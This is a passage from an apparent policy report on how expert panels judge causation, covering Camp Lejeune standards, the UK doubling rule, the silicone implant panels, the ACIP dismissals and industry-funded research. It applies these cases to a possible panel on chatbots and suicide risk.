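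Plaintiffs hoped it would free them from proving specific causation. They argued that anyone who had spent 30 days on the base and had a disease the water could cause should win. The US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Order* (2024) rejected this, holding that plaintiffs must prove both general and specific causation under the lower standard. The court compared the plaintiffs to people standing outside in a thunderstorm, who are all exposed to lightning though it may strike none of them. Some members of Congress want to reverse the ruling. A bill summary from the Office of Senator Tillis says that victims should have to show only general causation, and Murphy's proposed *Technical Corrections to the Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022* (2026) would amend the law so that plaintiffs have to connect only the type of contaminant with the type of harm.

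The US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Order* (2026), by three of the court's judges in June, says that scientists may not relax their own methods to match the lower standard. An expert may conclude that causation is as likely as not, but must reach that conclusion by the methods of the field. The judges said that experts who use the Bradford Hill method, a common checklist for deciding whether an association is causal, must first have a statistically significant association, meaning one whose 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 1.

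The judges were right that Congress doesn't make a study better or worse by changing the burden of proof, but their insistence on statistical significance is harder to defend. The combined estimate for C8 and kidney cancer would fail at the first step because it narrowly missed significance, even though a reasonable scientist could consider a real effect at least as likely as not. Cranor's complaint about the standards of research journals applies here too, since a strict test at the start can exclude evidence that would pass a more generous test at the end.

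The parties then disagreed about which opinions the ruling excluded. A *Proposed Order* (2026) filed that month would bar all opinions from Steven Bird, one of the plaintiffs' experts, on whether the water causes bladder cancer. The Plaintiffs' Leadership Group replied in *PLG's Response to Defendant's Substantive Argument in Defendant's Proposed Order* (2026) that, for leukaemia and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, Bird had used the stricter "more likely than not" standard all along.

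The government also offers some claimants a fixed settlement without a trial, for diseases it chose based on a federal health agency's assessment of the evidence. The US Department of Justice's *Camp Lejeune Justice Act Claims* explains that the offer excludes several diseases that the Department of Veterans Affairs presumes the water caused, partly because the evidence of causation is weaker. A veteran with one of these diseases can therefore receive benefits without being offered a fixed settlement.

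### Hazard classes at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances and occupations by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A "probably carcinogenic", Group 2B "possibly carcinogenic" and Group 3 "not classifiable". IARC does not assign percentages to "probably" and "possibly".

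IARC calls the human evidence "limited" when studies of people show a credible association but cannot rule out chance, bias or other causes. Limited human evidence alone normally leads to Group 2B. Strong support from animal experiments or from research on mechanisms can raise the classification to 2A, as happened with the herbicide glyphosate. Lawyers later fought over that classification in court.

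These classes describe hazard, or whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances, not how many cancers it causes at ordinary levels of exposure. Welding fumes are in Group 1, along with tobacco smoke. But IIAC's *Minutes of the hybrid meeting* (2025) record that when the British council discussed welders in October 2025, it noted that IARC had found only slightly raised risks of cancer, "nowhere near doubled". So IARC could be confident that welding fumes cause cancer while the council could still doubt that they had caused most welders' cancers.

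### The British doubling rule

UK law lets ministers add a disease to the benefit list only if they can attribute individual cases to the claimant's work with "reasonable certainty". Attribution is easier for diseases that hardly occur outside certain jobs, such as the lung disease that coal dust causes in miners. For diseases with many causes, the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council interprets reasonable certainty as more likely than not and generally looks for several independent studies in which the risk is "more than doubled" (annual report, IIAC 2025).

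The council reasons from the formula that at an RR of 2, half of the affected workers would have become ill anyway, and nobody can tell which half. It concludes that above 2, any given worker's illness is more likely than not to have come from the job. Greenland and Robins criticised this step because the job may have brought on illness sooner in some of the workers who would have become ill anyway.

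In practice the rule excludes many diseases that work causes. Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, objects that people with cancer of the larynx from asbestos went without the benefit because their risk was around double but not definitely more than double. Germany, France, Denmark and Italy compensated people for the same disease, and British officials estimated only three cases a year.

The council has begun to reconsider its doubling rule. Its October 2025 minutes note that the rule is the council's own invention, does not appear in legislation and could be made less restrictive. One member also thought it unclear how the rule treats confidence intervals, for instance whether the whole interval has to lie above 2. In IIAC's January *Minutes of the hybrid meeting* (2026), a member says the council may already proceed without a doubling if other evidence is strong enough.

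### Setting the threshold by its costs

Every one of these rules trades one kind of mistake against another. Decision theory offers a way to make the trade explicit. Let p be the probability that a link exists, C1 the cost of finding a link that isn't there and C2 the cost of missing one that is. If the panel finds a link, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C1. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C2. Finding a link is the cheaper choice when

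p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed harm and a false finding are equally serious mistakes, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is four times as serious, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a false finding is four times as serious, the threshold is 80%.

On this account, a 50% threshold makes sense for ordinary civil cases, because a company wrongly ordered to pay loses about as much as an injured person wrongly refused compensation. For a regulator considering a warning label, a probability of 20%, or even 5%, could be enough, because the label costs little and the harm may be a death. Withdrawing a product that many people find useful would require a higher probability. If a panel estimates a 30% chance that a chatbot raises the risk of suicide, that might therefore justify a warning to parents, even though it is well below what a plaintiff needs.

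The formula depends on how bad each mistake is, and the parties to a dispute will not agree on that. If a company thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and a parents' group thinks a missed harm is 20 times worse, the company's threshold is 50% and the parents' is about 5%. Epidemiologists cannot settle that disagreement, but they can publish the probability and let courts, regulators and legislators each apply their own threshold. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for a better study, which may be the best choice when one is under way and the harm is not urgent.

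The C8 settlement set the threshold at just over 50%. A missed link would end every claim over that disease, while DuPont could still contest each case if the panel found a link by mistake. An outsider weighing those consequences might have chosen a lower threshold, but the residents had accepted this one as part of a wider bargain.

### One body of evidence under every standard

Suppose the disease in the solvent example is a cancer. Researchers have followed two groups of workers over time, and the combined results give an RR of 1.4 with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 1.9. There has been no randomised trial, because nobody could ethically assign people to breathe solvent.

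Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time, so the result is statistically significant. But the interval allows only for chance, not for bias, so this does not mean the link is 97% likely to be real. For example, the solvent workers may smoke more. A hidden factor that doubled the risk of the cancer and was twice as common among the exposed workers would not quite explain the whole result, but a much weaker one could pull the lower end of the interval down to 1. Suppose the panel weighs all this, along with some laboratory evidence of a plausible mechanism, and puts the probability of a causal link at 60%.

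| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C8 "probable link" | Link | 60% is more likely than not |
| Agent Orange Act | Positive association | The evidence for an association outweighs the evidence against it |
| National Academies' Agent Orange categories | Limited or suggestive | Other differences between the groups could explain the result |
| Camp Lejeune, general causation | Met | 60% is above "at least as likely as not" |
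| Camp Lejeune, specific causation | Not met by this evidence alone | The plaintiff needs evidence about their own exposure and history |
| IARC | Probably Group 2B | Human evidence is limited; strong animal or mechanistic evidence could raise it to 2A |
| UK doubling rule | Not listed | The whole interval lies below 2 |
| Cost rule, missed harm four times as costly | Link | 60% is above 20% |

The two benefit schemes differ the most from each other. Out of every 1,000 people exposed to the solvent, 14 develop the cancer, and if the link is real, 4 of them would not have developed it without the exposure. A presumption like the one for Agent Orange would pay all 14, while the British rule would pay none. Neither scheme can identify the 4, so the first would also pay 10 people who would have become ill anyway, and the second would turn away 4 whom the solvent harmed.

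If the panel had put the probability at 50%, the evidence would no longer meet the C8 standard but would still meet the Camp Lejeune standard for general causation. No panel can measure such a probability to the nearest percentage point, so the difference matters mainly when the members say they cannot decide either way. At 40%, the evidence would meet neither standard, but the cost rule would still favour finding a link. The British verdict is the same in all three cases because it depends on the size of the effect. Even if the panel were certain that the solvent caused cancer, an RR of 1.4 would not put it on the list.

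### "No link" and "too little evidence"

A panel may fail to find a link because it has good evidence that the exposure does no appreciable harm, or because it has too little evidence to tell. Suppose one study of a drug reports a relative risk of 1.0 with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.05, and a study of another drug reports the same relative risk with an interval from 0.3 to 3.3. Neither result is statistically significant, but the first study rules out all but a very small increase in risk, while the second is compatible with a tripling.

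Studies of rare outcomes are often too small to detect a real increase in risk. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people a year die of some cause and that an exposure raises the figure to 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a study with equal numbers of exposed and unexposed people would need about 280 deaths, or about 2.3 million people followed for a year. A study the size of the C8 survey, which had 69,030 participants, would record about eight. Suicide is roughly this rare in many countries, so if a one-year study of 70,000 chatbot users found no significant increase in suicides, that would be very weak evidence that chatbots don't raise the risk.

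The C8 agreement allowed only two verdicts, so a lack of evidence protected DuPont as much as good evidence of no effect. The National Academies' Agent Orange categories avoided this by separating inadequate evidence from evidence of no association, and IARC's Group 3 does not mean that a substance is safe. The 2008 scheme behind the Camp Lejeune standard is less clear, because its "below equipoise" group combines diseases that the exposure probably doesn't cause with diseases that nobody has studied enough to judge.

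A third verdict, "undetermined", would preserve claims while researchers looked for better evidence. The defendant would lose some of the finality that made the C8 bargain attractive to DuPont, so the parties would probably have to limit how long a question could stay open. Without a third verdict, though, a company that holds the relevant data has a reason to withhold them from the panel, because every gap in the evidence makes a finding of "no link" more likely.

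## Who should choose the members, and what keeps them independent?

When the evidence is closely balanced, the verdict may depend on who sits on the panel. Two competent epidemiologists could read the same studies and reach opposite verdicts under the C8 standard if one put the probability of a link at 45% and the other at 55%. Each side therefore has reason to care who appoints the members.

DuPont and the residents chose the C8 panel together, so neither could later complain that the other had stacked it. That method is possible only when both sides want a panel or will at least accept one. Otherwise someone else has to choose. Judges chose the experts in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, and the US government chooses the members of its advisory committee on vaccines.

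### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert witness whom neither side has hired. Lawyers for both sides can question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition, and again in front of the jury. The parties usually pay the expert's fees.

Judges seldom use their power to appoint experts. They have to find someone qualified, neutral and willing, and the search costs money and delays the case. They have tended to appoint people they already know, according to *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Lawyers lose control over part of the evidence, and they worry that jurors will simply believe the judge's expert. Many scientists don't want to be cross-examined. The study advises judges to appoint a panel only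 in extraordinary cases.

In the breast implant litigation, women alleged that silicone gel from their implants had caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Some alleged a new, "atypical" disease. *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (US District Court for the District of Oregon, 1996) describes it as a combination drawn from hundreds of symptoms common in the general population, which made the claim very hard to test. In June 1992 the federal courts gathered the cases into a multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which one judge handles the stages before trial. Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama had received more than 27,000 cases by October 1999.

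### Four advisers in Oregon

In January 1996 Pointer sent about 70 cases back to Oregon, where Judge Robert Jones prepared them for trial. The manufacturers filed 25 motions asking Jones to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on causation. He wanted scientists to help him rule on the motions, not to testify, so he bypassed Rule 706 and relied on a court's inherent power to take technical advice.

Judge Jones appointed his first cousin Richard Jones, a biochemist and former acting president of Oregon Health Sciences University, to find the advisers. Neither side objected. Richard Jones began with about 75 names and narrowed them to 31, but most of the people he contacted were too busy. A prominent local rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of Oregon's other rheumatologists had endorsed the statement. That ruled them out, so Richard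 Jones recruited a rheumatologist from Seattle. He could not find a toxicologist, so the judge settled for a biochemist, who joined after the main hearing. The epidemiologist had been helping to screen candidates for the post before he took it.

The advisers delivered separate reports in September 1996, about four months after the search began. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned in ways their field accepts. Jones still excluded the plaintiffs' epidemiologists' testimony as unreliable, and held that none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a relative risk high enough to prove causation under Oregon law. That December he excluded all the plaintiffs' scientific evidence linking implants to these diseases. *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants* (Sanders and Kaye, 1997) says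 the decision "made legal history".

The exercise cost only about $76,000. It was also quick, but partly because the lawyers had little say. They knew almost nothing about the advisers' views and could question them only briefly, at a hearing three days after the reports arrived. Jones told Hooper and colleagues that he had restricted contact to protect the advisers' independence. He suspended his ruling until a national panel had reported, and the cases then settled, so no appeal court reviewed the procedure.

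### The national panel

One of the manufacturers had suggested a national panel to Pointer in 1994. He declined because it would be expensive and the science was changing so fast that the findings might soon be out of date. Two years later the plaintiffs asked for one. Judges in Oregon and New York had begun looking for their own experts, and the plaintiffs' national committee feared that local panels would multiply and that the manufacturers' lawyers would overwhelm local lawyers. The committee also trusted Pointer more than it trusted some other judges. One plaintiffs' lawyer called the request an act of desperation, because judges seemed likely to exclude the plaintiffs' experts and end the cases before any jury heard them.

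The manufacturers now objected, mainly arguing that a judge handling only pretrial proceedings could not appoint witnesses for the trials. Pointer noted that they had changed their position and granted the plaintiffs' request on 30 May 1996. The side that expected to lose was more eager for the process, as in Mazur's science courts.

Pointer left the choice of scientists to a selection panel that the New York judges had created. Its members were a law professor, a mathematician and a physicist with legal training, and Pointer added three doctors, including Richard Jones. The six spoke to hundreds of scientists by telephone over six months. They wanted active researchers, preferably full professors, who knew the relevant fields but had never studied implants or taken a position on them. They would not take nominations from the American College of Rheumatology, which had declared that studies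 showed no link. They also sold their shares in the twenty or so companies involved.

Checking for conflicts took about half of the selectors' time. Candidates had to sign a questionnaire about their ties to the parties. One candidate said on the telephone that he had no conflicts, but when asked to sign, he refused and revealed that he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee.

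All four members had refused at least once before agreeing to serve. They were Betty Diamond, an immunologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine; Barbara Hulka, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina; Nancy Kerkvliet, a toxicologist at Oregon State University; and Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist at the University of Ottawa. The selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the members' duties lasted more than two and a half years.

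Pointer asked them whether existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases, atypical versions of them, or failures of the immune system. They also had to say whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree. Unlike the C8 panel, they did no studies of their own on patients. They read published research, starting with more than 35 feet of documents from the parties, and questioned the parties' experts at two conferences.

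In November 1998 the panel reported that it found no scientific basis for the claim. Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or together. Kerkvliet concluded that most of the animal data showed no effect on autoimmune disease. Diamond found many of the studies badly designed but saw no sign that silicone disrupted women's immune systems. Tugwell noted that many of the symptoms were common in the general population and that nothing distinctive set the women with implants apart.

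According to one plaintiffs' lawyer, Pointer told the members to apply their own fields' standards of proof, which is the error Cranor warned about. The instruction probably did not change the outcome here, because Hulka found no association at all, and a later review by the Institute of Medicine agreed with the panel.

### What the panel cost and what happened to the claims

The experts and the search for them cost about $940,000. The two lawyers Pointer appointed to represent the scientists cost the parties nearly $1.2 million more, and editing the videos of the scientists' testimony had cost another $165,000 by December 2000. The total of nearly $2.3 million was about 30 times the cost of the Oregon advisers, or about $84 for each of the 27,000 cases.

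Some of the money and time went to waste. Most members told Hooper and colleagues that firmer deadlines would have let them finish in a year. Nobody chaired the panel, and one member had to assemble the final report from chapters in different computer formats. Pointer had planned for the videos to be the main product, so that juries across the country could watch the same testimony, but editors were still working on them in March 2001, when few cases were left.

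The written report mattered more. Cases settled about as often as before, but for less, because claims over connective tissue disease lost value and dropped out of the negotiations. Women could still claim for local injuries, such as ruptured implants, which the panel had not studied. Courts cited the report, along with other reviews, when they excluded experts who blamed silicone for disease. One federal judge did not let a jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

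Opinions of the panel depended largely on who had won. Defence lawyers said it gave judges without scientific training the confidence to rule. Most plaintiffs' lawyers thought it had failed to resolve the scientific questions. All four members said they would consider serving again, although some had been shocked when the plaintiffs demanded their private notes. Pointer had ruled that the members were witnesses, not judges, so their notes and conversations had no general protection.

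### A member's payments from a manufacturer

In February 1999, the plaintiffs learned from depositions of a possible conflict of interest. One member had raised money from two manufacturers for a professional conference unrelated to implants. During the screening, he had disclosed $5,000 from one but not $500 from the other. The second company had also paid him $750 to attend a half-day meeting, and its foreign subsidiary was funding work by a statistician on his team. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identified the member as Tugwell and the second company as Bristol-Myers Squibb. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel and withdraw its report.

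Pointer refused on 19 April 1999, the day before the members were due to give their videotaped testimony. He found Tugwell's work impartial and said Tugwell had reasonably believed he could have such contacts. Pointer had forbidden the members to discuss implants with the companies but had deliberately left them free to deal with the companies on other matters. Most of the contacts had taken place after the report came out. He still let the plaintiffs cross-examine Tugwell about the payments, because there was at least an arguable appearance of bias. Tugwell threatened to resign if anyone asked about them, but he answered every question.

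The sums were small, and nothing suggests that they affected the findings. But the dispute brought national publicity to a panel whose main asset was its neutrality, and better paperwork could have prevented most of the dispute. The questionnaire required members to notify the selection panel of any changes, but that panel had already dissolved. The list of companies omitted the foreign subsidiary, and nobody had screened the statistician. Pointer later said that he should have put the rules on conflicts in writing, and that under a stricter definition at least one of the four would not have served.

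### A government that replaced its committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how Americans should use vaccines, and insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends. Its members are outside experts, but the health secretary appoints them and can dismiss them. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines who had become health secretary that February, dismissed all 17 members. He announced the first replacements two days later.

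Choosing members had normally taken about two years and involved public calls for nominations, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Murphy (2026) found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the process took less than four months under Kennedy, even on the most generous view. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the committee's working groups, calling the societies "special interest groups".

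By the end of 2025 the new committee had voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. The CDC adopted all three changes. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without consulting the committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, relying on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and for the work they do. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the groups were likely to win. He found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. He acknowledged that many of the others were accomplished in their own fields,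 but the committee's charter called for expertise in immunisation. He suspended 13 of the appointments, the new committee's votes and the January cuts, according to BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP vaccine schedules*.

The order was preliminary, and the government appealed in April. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". In *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the government argues that the medical groups had no right to challenge the appointments and that an appointment is not the kind of final decision a court can review. It did not appeal the suspension of the votes or of the January cuts.

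At a hearing in Boston on 6 October 2026, the appeal judges had doubts about Murphy's order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law allowed a court to block the appointees, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. No decision had been reported as of early December. President Trump responded to a legal setback with an executive order recommending fewer childhood vaccines, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

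The power to dismiss members proved as important as the power to choose them. One official replaced a committee of 17 in two days, and the CDC had acted on the new members' advice by the time the courts responded nine months later. Murphy's order also left the country with no working committee, because it blocked the replacements without reinstating the original members. Even a favourable ruling on appeal would not oblige the government to listen to the committee, since the January cuts and the executive order both bypassed it.

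Murphy and Pointer also seem to disagree about expertise, but the two committees had different jobs. Murphy wanted ACIP members who had worked on vaccines, and ACIP gives continuing advice about how to use vaccines, which takes practical knowledge. Pointer's selectors rejected anyone who had worked on implants. Pointer's panel had to answer one disputed question, and people who had already published an answer would have been judging their own work. A panel on whether chatbots cause suicides would resemble Pointer's, and an epidemiologist who has studied suicide for twenty years could serve on it without having studied chatbots.

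### Are there enough independent experts on AI?

Many of the people who know most about chatbots have worked for chatbot companies, taken research money from them or criticised them in public. The plaintiffs in the implant litigation argued more broadly that, as companies replaced governments as the main source of research money, subtle biases had spread so widely that looking for neutral scientists was pointless.

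Pointer answered that accepting this would have excluded a large share of academics, perhaps including the best qualified. One member, asked whether colleagues had grants from drug or device companies, joked that many of a faculty of 200 would lose their jobs without them. A rule that excludes anyone with any tie to industry may leave only people who have no ties because they know little about the subject. It can also bias the panel if it admits critics of the companies but excludes former employees.

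The argument is sound, but the implant cases suggest that it is stronger in some fields than in others. Toxicologists were scarce because so many had worked for the manufacturers. There were plenty of rheumatologists, but in Oregon most had taken sides. The selectors still filled all four places under fairly strict rules, partly because they searched nationally instead of in one state. The selection cost $62,498 in fees and expenses, less than 3% of the total cost of the panel and its lawyers.

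For a panel on chatbots and suicide, independent experts would probably be hardest to find among specialists in how the models work. Epidemiologists, statisticians and psychiatrists who study suicide are less likely to depend on AI companies, though some will have advised one. The panel could therefore apply strict conflict-of-interest rules to its voting members and take technical advice from people with closer ties to the companies. These advisers would disclose their ties, answer questions on the record and have no vote. Pointer's panel did something similar when it questioned the parties' own experts.

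### Rules for members

Candidates should disclose their ties in writing before appointment. The implant questionnaire is a useful model because it separated conflicts of interest, such as shares in a defendant, from bias, such as a public commitment to one answer. It covered members of the candidate's household and, for some questions, colleagues in the same department. It exempted diversified mutual funds, and a "yes" did not automatically exclude anyone. A version for AI should also cover stock options from former jobs, free computing power or special access to models, and paid work for plaintiffs' law firms. The panel's assistants should complete it too. Members should update their answers every few months and send them to a named official who stays in post until the panel finishes, with copies to both sides.

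The selectors should exclude anyone who has a financial stake in a company whose product the panel is judging, is currently paid by either side, or has published an answer to the question before the panel. They should apply the last rule carefully. Diamond had helped draft a statement on implants for the American College of Rheumatology, but it said only that more information could be expected on some diseases, and the selectors accepted her. By the same reasoning, someone who has criticised OpenAI over privacy could still judge whether its chatbot causes delusions. Former employees could serve if they hold no shares and left some time ago. Three years would be a reasonable gap, though any figure is somewhat arbitrary, and choosing it before anyone knows whom it will exclude is more important than the exact number.

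Recusal, in which a member steps aside from part of the work, suits narrower conflicts. The implant questionnaire listed reviewing one's own research as a form of bias, yet the C8 panel's members weighed their own studies. This was defensible because both sides had agreed that the panel would do research before anyone knew the results. A sensible rule would make members step aside when the panel assesses work they did before joining, but let them assess the panel's own studies. Recusal is awkward on a panel of three or four, where one absence may remove a whole discipline. One member of the implant panel wanted two experts in each field. That might have doubled the cost, so a trained substitute for each field may be the better compromise.

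Members appointed to settle one dispute should serve until they deliver their findings, by a set deadline. Members of a standing panel, which may be needed for chatbots because they change so often, should serve fixed, staggered terms. If each of nine members served six years and three terms ended every two years, a government would need at least about two years to replace a majority through ordinary appointments. Members should also agree not to work for either side for a period after they leave, because the prospect of a job can influence someone as much as a past job.

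Staggered terms do little to protect a panel's independence if an official can dismiss everyone at once. The rules should allow removal only for stated reasons, such as hiding a conflict, failing to do the work or becoming unable to do it. Someone other than the appointing official should decide each case separately and publish the reasons. Kennedy said he dismissed all 17 vaccine advisers to restore public trust. A general charge of bias is easy to make against any group of experts, but a case-by-case rule would have required evidence against each adviser.

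The official who oversees a panel must not also be able to rewrite its rules. ACIP, the US vaccine advisory committee, had a charter and a plan for balancing its membership, but Health Secretary Kennedy signed the latest charter himself, and in December 2025 the government repealed the regulation requiring such plans. A panel on AI would be safer if a statute or a court-approved agreement set the rules on removing members, because a minister could not change those rules alone.

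## Who should pay for the research?

A panel that carries out its own studies needs a lot of money. DuPont paid about $105 million for the C8 survey and research. The company accused of causing a harm is often the only party that can afford this, and it also has the most to lose from the findings. Governments could pay instead, but some of them are now suing OpenAI, so they are not obviously neutral either.

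### How sponsorship affects published findings

Most of the evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Researchers collect studies of drugs or medical devices and compare how often those paid for by the manufacturers favour the product with how often the rest do. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined the results of 75 such papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

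A Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored medical studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Yet the review found no difference on most standard checks of quality, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (concealing who received which treatment). A panel therefore could not remove the bias just by grading each study's methods. A sponsor can also influence the evidence by choosing a convenient question or leaving unwelcome results unpublished.

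The review is much less informative about harms, which matter most in a dispute over chatbots. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and the estimate was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93.

Research on mobile phones is a closer parallel. Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects of Mobile Phone Use*, reviewed 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit. Nine of the 11 experiments funded by public agencies or charities reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with four of the 12 funded by the industry alone.

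The industry's experiments also measured more outcomes, typically 17 or 18 compared with 10. If the radiation had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of 17 outcomes would be significant by chance about 58% of the time, or in about seven experiments out of 12. Only four of the 12 reported a significant outcome, which might mean that some positive results went unreported. But outcomes within one experiment tend to be related, which lowers the expected number, and 12 experiments are too few to be sure. Huss and colleagues also warned that public funders might favour researchers who expect to find harm. Experiments funded by both industry and other sources had the best methods, and 10 of those 14 reported an effect.

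A newer review, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger gap in 500 studies of meat and health. Of the studies funded by the meat industry, 75% reached favourable conclusions, compared with 10% of independently funded ones, a ratio of about seven. The review describes studies with any industry tie as "16 times more likely" to favour meat, but that figure is an odds ratio (16.4), which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. The gap doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may choose researchers who already think well of meat.

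Funding terms also seem to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product when industry was the only funder, compared with 80% when it shared the cost. In *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry*, 81% of trials favoured the drug when the funder held the data and the publication rights, compared with 63% when it did not. Companies may keep tighter control over drugs they expect to succeed, so these differences probably overstate the effect of control.

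Research on social media already depends heavily on the companies it studies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent funding, collaboration or employment by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found ties for 49% of the papers, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. The ties were especially common in research on users who share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics. The researchers could not show that the companies caused this pattern, but a company would benefit from having scientists study its users' choices instead of its product.

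### Two industry programmes that lost public trust

The tobacco companies showed how much funders can influence research by choosing the questions. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, they announced in newspapers across the United States that they would fund research into smoking and health. The body they created later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Outside scientists on its advisory board chose most of the grants, and most recipients could publish what they found. But much of the money went to research on the general biology of cancer and other diseases, which could produce good science for decades without testing whether cigarettes caused those diseases.

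Company lawyers also selected "special projects", which bypassed the advisory board and helped the companies prepare for lawsuits. The companies supplied the money and could withdraw it. Freddy Homburger found cancers in hamsters that had breathed cigarette smoke. He said the Council pressed him to describe the cancers as something milder and then stopped funding him. The companies closed the Council under their 1998 settlement with the states. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had used it to deceive the public about smoking. The National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023) quotes Nicholas Chartres, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that other industries have since copied these strategies.

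The US mobile phone industry's programme failed for different reasons. It began in 1993, after a widely publicised lawsuit alleged that a phone had caused a woman's fatal brain cancer. The president of the industry's trade association, CTIA, conceded that some people would find industry-sponsored research suspect and asked the government to appoint a panel to review it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry to Pay for Research on Cellular Safety*. But when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a joint programme, CTIA declined because it feared bureaucratic delay. It set up its own research group under George Carlo, a public health scientist, and promised $25 million over five years.

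At first, CTIA paid the group monthly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in 1994 that this could raise doubts about the group's objectivity, according to its 2001 report *Mobile Phone Health Issues*. In 1995 the group became a separate nonprofit, Wireless Technology Research (WTR), with a "blind escrow account", in which a third party was supposed to hold the money. But CTIA filled the account in instalments, and it was about $4 million short in the first year, according to RCR Wireless' *Research Fund May Fall $4M Short of Goal*. By 1996 WTR was late in paying scientists and had barely begun its laboratory work, RCR Wireless' *True Goals of WTR Questioned by Industry* reported.

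Carlo told Multinational Monitor that the industry cut off his funding after he found that digital phones interfered with pacemakers, and resumed it only after negotiations. That is his own account, but the payment schedule made such pressure possible. Carlo also warned that research would stop unless the companies agreed to cover the legal liabilities of scientists who had been sued, according to RCR Wireless' *WTR, CTIA at Odds Over Lawsuit Monies*.

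WTR also had too little supervision. Carlo chaired its three-member board, ran its daily work, and did not report to CTIA or anyone else. No federal agency oversaw the research. In 1997, a review board of outside scientists complained that WTR was secretive about its finances and did not always follow expert advice on what to study. WTR spent about $28 million, and scientists and officials told GAO that it had produced too little for the money. WTR and CTIA refused to release the audits, according to RCR Wireless' *Controversy Follows WTR to the End*.

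In May 1999 Carlo announced that two of the studies had raised concerns, one about genetic damage in blood cells and the other about a rare tumour. The tumour study was unfinished, and its lead researcher disagreed with Carlo's interpretation. The researchers published it the following year and reported no association between phone use and brain tumours. CTIA then paid for follow-up research, this time with FDA oversight.

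### Two programmes that kept the sponsor at a distance

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of a similar dispute. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 required carmakers to test the health effects of exhaust fumes, but the companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's science. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Greenbaum, then HEI's president, calls the result "dueling, defensive science". He says the head of the EPA and the carmakers' chief executives agreed that there had to be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980.

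The EPA and the carmakers pay equal shares of HEI's core programme. They approve the members of its board, who may not be affiliated with either, but the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. Sponsors, scientists and environmental groups suggest topics for a five-year plan. The research committee settles the priorities, holds open competitions for grants and oversees the studies. The review committee, which has no part in choosing studies, assesses each final report and publishes a commentary with it. This separation matters because people who chose an expensive study may be reluctant to admit that it failed. Researchers can publish in journals without HEI's approval. HEI publishes all results, including negative ones, and takes no position on policy.

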